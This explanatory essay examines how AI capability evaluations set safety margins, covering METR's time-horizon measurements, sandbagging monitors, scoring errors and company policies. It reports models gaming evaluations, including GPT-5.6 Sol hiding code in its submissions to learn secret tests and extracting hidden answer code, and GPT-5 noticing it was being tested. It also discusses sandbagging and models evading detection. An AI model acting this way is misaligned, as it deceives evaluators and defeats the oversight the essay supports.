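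METR replies that its tests tend to overestimate real-world ability. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from November 2025, METR observes that agents which could do many hour-long programming tasks also made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. It therefore treats benchmark results as rough upper bounds on real-world ability. This is reasonable for threats that resemble long, messy software work, such as an agent that has to pay for its own servers while hiding from the police, but it doesn't help in a field where the model is unusually strong. Some of the gap between clean and messy tasks may also be an elicitation gap that a better scaffold would close.

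### Comparing the evaluators with the attacker

Clymer's post for Redwood Research treats the second premise as a comparison of labour and skill between the red team and the attackers. His red team of 100 contractors outnumbers the likely *combined* pool of lone-wolf terrorists, so it accounts for both the typical attacker and the chance that one of many gets lucky.

But lone attackers can use the scaffolds and fine-tuning methods that the open-source community publishes. Clymer answers that the red team can read the same publications. He suggests dividing a deployment into short periods, treating methods as fixed within each one, and repeating the test as methods advance. The red team then has to outdo only the lone attackers, who start from the same published methods. This doesn't work if the reference actor is the research community itself, which Clymer thinks no developer can imitate.

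Evaluators are often short of time, whereas someone who had stolen the model's weights would have no deadline. METR (2024), in an example protocol for testing autonomous agents, aimed for an evaluation that a small team could finish in about a month with a few million dollars. METR had two weeks to evaluate GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. On 12 November 2025, it learned that a bug might have affected the version it was testing. It collected its main results after that, and shared a preliminary report with OpenAI two days later.

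Evaluators also have advantages over most attackers. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, METR (2026) received a "railfree" version, access to the model's raw reasoning, and a guide to setting up OpenAI's own coding scaffold. These advantages are much smaller over an attacker who has the weights and can fine-tune the model freely.

### Effort, progress and scoring

Fine-tuning can remove some kinds of sandbagging, but METR's assessments of OpenAI models have relied more on the models' written reasoning. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, a monitoring model screened 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. When METR read the reasoning itself, it found that GPT-5 sometimes wrote that it was being tested, and once named the exact METR task. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR examined 81 transcripts. The monitor it used on most of them had caught 79% of artificial examples of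 sandbagging in an earlier check.

METR also argued against sandbagging from the consistency of the scores, much as Clymer does. A sandbagging model would have had to match both the trend and its own results on other benchmarks, including some that resemble its training tasks. METR thought 2025 models probably couldn't do this, but expected to need more rigorous methods, perhaps including fine-tuning, as models approached dangerous capability levels. The argument therefore gets weaker as models become more capable and a bound becomes more important.

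A breakthrough could make the premise about progress false. METR assumes in its forecasts that there will be no exceptional advance in algorithms and no unusually large increase in computing. As of November 2025, it had been making these forecasts for only about eight months. A longer record of accurate forecasts would help, but it couldn't rule out a sudden jump. The practical safeguard is to repeat the tests often, as Clymer suggests, though this no longer helps once someone has copied the model's weights.

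Scoring errors can raise or lower the estimate of a model's ability, since undetected cheating can make a weak model pass and a faulty task can make a capable one fail. Evaluators can review the doubtful runs by hand and see how much the estimate changes. With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs, and METR's reviewers confirmed 14 as cheating. Scoring those runs as failures gave a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, and scoring them as successes gave about 3 hours 50 minutes. Leaving out seven faulty tasks instead gave 3 hours 28 minutes. All three figures lie within the 95% interval for the first, which ran from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, so METR had good reason to think that scoring didn't affect its conclusion.

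### A worked margin

Suppose a model has a measured horizon of 4 hours, and its developer considers 40 hours dangerous. The next test is six months away. The evaluators think that stronger elicitation could double the horizon today, and that horizons then double every four months. The projection is

projected horizon = measured horizon × elicitation factor × 2^(months to next test / doubling time)

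With these inputs, the projection is 4 × 2 × 2^(6/4) = 22.6 hours, which is below the 40-hour threshold by a factor of 1.8. The table shows how far each input could change, with the others fixed, before the projection reached the threshold.

| Input | Assumed value | Value that brings the projection to 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Measured horizon | 4 hours | 7.1 hours |
| Elicitation factor | 2 | 3.5 |
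| Time to the next test | 6 months | 9.3 months |
| Doubling time | 4 months | 2.6 months |

The projection is proportional to the measured horizon and the elicitation factor, but the waiting time and the doubling time are in the exponent. Waiting a year instead of six months raises the projection to 64 hours. With a six-month wait, a doubling time of seven months, the slower of two trends that METR considers, lowers the projection to 14.5 hours.

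Small errors in the same direction add up, even if each input seems to have room for error. With a measured horizon of 5 hours, an elicitation factor of 2.5, a seven-month wait and a doubling time of three and a half months, the projected horizon is 50 hours.

The first input is also uncertain. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the upper end of METR's interval was 2.2 times the central estimate. With the same relative uncertainty, the 4 hours in the example could be 8.6 hours, and the projection would be 49 hours. An evaluator who wants a bound should start from the upper end of the interval or combine the uncertainties in all the inputs.

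A model with a 50% horizon below 40 hours can also still complete some 40-hour tasks. METR expects a model's 80% horizon to be around four times shorter than its 50% horizon. On the kind of curve METR fits, this means the odds of success are inversely proportional to task length. At a 50% horizon of 22.6 hours, the model would complete 36% of 40-hour tasks. Even at the measured 4 hours, it would complete 9%. If a single success at a 40-hour task could cause serious harm, the developer needs a much lower threshold for the 50% horizon.

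Retries may raise these figures, but only on some tasks. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR also couldn't reliably tell whether a model had reached a threshold of 40 hours, because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A developer who used this margin would need longer tasks before the next test, or a threshold low enough to measure reliably with existing tasks.

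### One model or a series of models

The four-month doubling time in the example comes from comparing different models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the horizon measure, and METR (2026) later re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks. Each new model may have benefited from more computing, better data and new training methods, and evaluators test it with the scaffolds available at the time. An existing model can gain from new scaffolds, fine-tuning and larger budgets, but these don't give it everything that went into training its successor.

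The trend across models therefore usually overstates how fast one fixed model improves. If a quarter of the doublings come from methods that also work on existing models, the fixed model gains 0.375 doublings over six months instead of 1.5, and the projection falls from 22.6 to 10.4 hours. If the elicitation factor of 2 already covers everything people will discover before the next test, adding growth would count the same improvements twice, and the projection is 8 hours.

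An estimate that overstates growth is safe to use as an upper bound, but an estimate isn't guaranteed to overstate it. A fixed model's performance can jump when someone finds a method that suits it, as happened when OpenAI's post-training made GPT-4 a much better agent. A trend across models is also little help in predicting when such jumps will happen.

For some decisions, the faster trend is the right one. If a developer wants to know whether it can safely keep building new models for six months, the bound has to cover those new models. An evaluator should say whether a projection is for one model or for everything the developer may build, because the same 4-hour measurement gives 10 hours in the first case and 23 in the second.

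### METR's example protocol

METR's protocol of 2024 shows how these choices fit together. It sorts tasks into seven levels by the time they take people, starting at one to four minutes, with each level covering tasks four times as long as the one before. The evaluator averages the success rates within each level and adds the averages to get a score L. The horizon in hours is then

H = 4^L / 60

A model with success rates of 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% on the first five levels, and zero on the last two, has L = 3.34 and a horizon of 1.7 hours. (METR's later horizons come from a fitted curve instead.)

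Under this scoring rule, a gain in percentage points can be converted into an elicitation factor. Doubling the horizon takes an extra half level, or about 17 percentage points on each of three levels. The 8-point gain from METR's own scaffold work, applied to each of three levels, would multiply the horizon by only 1.4. The factor of 2 in the worked example would cover that gain, but not some of the larger gains from scaffolds designed for one kind of task.

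Before acting on the score, the developer chooses how much risk to accept, estimates what score would indicate a dangerous model, and adjusts the measured score for later improvements. The adjustment depends on the action. It has to account for the resulting model if the developer plans to scale up training, and for fine-tuning by outsiders if it plans to publish the weights. METR offers its measured elicitation gaps as a guide but doesn't set a general adjustment factor.

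The protocol is more definite about sampling error. If a safety case requires 95% confidence that the model is below the threshold, and the 95% interval includes the threshold, the evaluator has to run all the tasks again or treat the model as above it. METR asks for a statistical correction when evaluators stop as soon as the interval clears the threshold. Without one, repeated checks give the model extra chances to pass by luck. For instance, if five separate tests each had a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a model, the chance that at least one would do so is 23%. (Repeated checks on accumulating data are related to one another, so the increase is smaller.)

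As a deliberately cautious bound in the protocol, METR also thought that a model with a horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm, even after a further fourfold scale-up. Leading models have since passed the one-hour mark, including OpenAI's o3, which had a horizon of about an hour and a half in 2025.

METR's companion guidelines on elicitation build part of the margin into the score. Evaluators read the failed runs and sort them by how easily more work could fix them. METR calls a failure "spurious" if a small fix would remove it everywhere, as when a bug cuts off the instructions or the model refuses on ethical grounds. Evaluators can fix these failures and run the task again, or count the run as a success. A failure counts as real if the model reasons wrongly about a difficult concept. Trade-offs fall between the two groups. Fixing them for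 one task may harm another, as when the model reasons so carefully that it runs out of tokens. Evaluators can correct trade-offs during the final test or try to reduce them beforehand on practice tasks. METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way or confirmed that failures fall neatly into the three groups.

### What companies and the EU have written down

The numbers in company and EU rules mostly concern when to test. The size of the margin is usually a matter of judgement.

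Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, was an exception. It called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) and at least every three months. The tests were meant to give warning while the model was still a factor of six in effective compute short of the dangerous level. This margin was larger than the fourfold interval between tests, so training could continue while the tests ran. The second version, from October 2024, kept the fourfold trigger but allowed six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation to accumulate before a new round of tests. It called for informal forecasts of what might happen between rounds.

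One of the larger compute-equivalent gains that Davidson and colleagues estimated could use up even a sixfold buffer without any new training.

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first policy also committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next level. Version 3.0, which Anthropic calls a comprehensive rewrite, took effect in February 2026. It introduced published safety roadmaps and Risk Reports that quantify risk across all deployed models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which had reached version 3.4 by July, has sections on the contents and external review of these reports but none devoted to a fixed buffer. A reader judging the margin would therefore look first at the argument in each Risk Report.

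The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) describes its thresholds in words. It asks evaluators to approximate the high end of what attackers would elicit, using the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that rarely refuses. It treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on capability and requires OpenAI to allow for this uncertainty, but it doesn't specify a factor for doing so.

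The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show compliance with the AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter requires a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation in tests and for improvements after the assessment, but it doesn't specify how wide the margin should be. Elicitation also has to match what relevant attackers could do, and developers have to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

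Leaving the size of the margin open is partly justified, because a fixed factor that suits software tasks could be far too small for biology. But without a number, an outsider can't easily tell whether a developer kept to its margin or chose it after seeing the results. A developer could avoid this problem by publishing the inputs to its calculation before the test.

### METR on GPT-5 and its successor

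According to OpenAI's system card, METR thought in August 2025 that GPT-5 was unlikely to make AI researchers more than ten times faster, mislead them significantly about its abilities, sabotage AI development, or survive independently as a "rogue" system that acquires its own resources. METR also included a margin for further development. It expected these conclusions to hold provided the next improvement was no greater than the one from o3 to GPT-5.

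The horizon had risen by a factor of 1.5 between those two models, from about 1 hour 30 minutes to 2 hours 15 minutes. Another increase by that factor would bring it to about 3 hours 20 minutes. METR later saw a problem with defining the margin this way, because a promise that the next model is safe if it is not much more capable leaves open how capable it will be. In its next assessment, METR therefore defined the margin by time.

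That assessment was of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and its result of 2 hours 42 minutes was only a fifth longer than GPT-5's. METR then estimated a worst case for the following six months:

1. It resampled its data many times, and each time estimated both the model's horizon and the growth rate across OpenAI's past models.
2. It started the growth 60 days before the model's release, because OpenAI might have had a similar model in internal use by then.
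3. For each future date, it took the value that 97.5% of the projections stayed below.

The result for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes, five times the measured horizon. METR set its final upper bound at 20 hours to allow for other reasonable ways of doing the calculation.

The projection has no separate factor for stronger elicitation. METR instead checked several possible sources of underestimation and found none large enough to change its conclusion. For example, the model made only modest gains beyond 5 million tokens per attempt and seemed to do worse in OpenAI's Codex scaffold than in METR's own.

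When METR both counted the cheating runs as successes and removed the seven faulty tasks, the horizon rose to 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval of 2 to 17.4 hours. Doubling the upper end would give about 35 hours, well above the 20-hour bound. METR had reasons not to use this combination. It considered the cheating unambiguous, and it had looked for faulty tasks only among the failures, so removing them could only raise the score. Still, the 20-hour bound holds only if METR's scoring was right.

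METR considered 20 hours too low for either of the dangers it was assessing. To make researchers ten times faster, AI agents would have to do nearly all of the engineering with little supervision. If checking an agent's code takes 15% of the time that writing it would have taken, the speed-up can't exceed 6.7 times, even if the agent's work is instant. METR expected checking to take more than 10% in at least some areas, which would keep the speed-up there below ten times. It also thought rogue replication would require far more reliability than these agents were likely to have.

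Both assessments depended on OpenAI's answers to a checklist. OpenAI stated, among other things, that nobody had artificially suppressed relevant abilities and that it had shared any elicitation technique known to improve performance drastically. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR said that it had not verified these statements and assumed they were true. METR wrote in its *Progress Report* (2025) that the checklist had increased its confidence in the GPT-5 results. That is fair, since a developer knows things about its model that a two-week test can't reveal, but it means that the second and third premises depend partly on trust in OpenAI.

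METR also noted that its GPT-5 assessment came too late for some dangers. Misuse inside the company and theft of the weights can happen before release, so the best time for precautions had passed before METR received access. A test before or during training could help, but its margin would also have to cover any capabilities the model gained in the rest of training.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

By June 2026, the scoring problem had become too large for a safety margin to cover. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

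| Treatment of the cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

These treatments make different assumptions about missing data. When a model cheats, the evaluator doesn't learn whether it could have done the task honestly. Counting every such run as a failure assumes it never could, and counting every one as a success assumes it always could. The honest horizon should lie roughly between these two results, apart from sampling error. Leaving the runs out assumes Sol would have done about as well on them without cheating as it did on similar runs where it didn't cheat, and it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

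Marking cheats as failures is sensible for a leaderboard, but it can make an upper bound too low, because a model that found a shortcut may also have been able to solve the task without it. It would be better to repair the tasks and run them again, or to give the model clearer instructions, since METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat.

Even the lowest estimate would have been too high for the earlier arguments to hold. The interval around 11.3 hours extends to 40 hours, twice the bound METR used for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and that is before allowing for future growth. In the worked example, a measured horizon of 11.3 hours gives a projection of 64 hours, well above the hypothetical threshold of 40 hours.

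METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, and concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research. It therefore believed that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. The conclusion may well be right, but the support for it is weaker than in 2025, because the other scores came from the developer and the trend only indicates what to expect from a typical new model, not whether a particular model has departed from it.

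METR was somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious misalignment. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published assessment. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

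OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published two weeks later, treats Sol and two smaller models as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. For these fields, OpenAI no longer needs to show that the models fall below "High", and the case for release depends on its safeguards. OpenAI still needs an upper bound to show that they fall below "Critical". In AI self-improvement, OpenAI judged that none of the three reached "High", so the case for releasing them still depends on a claim about what they can't do.
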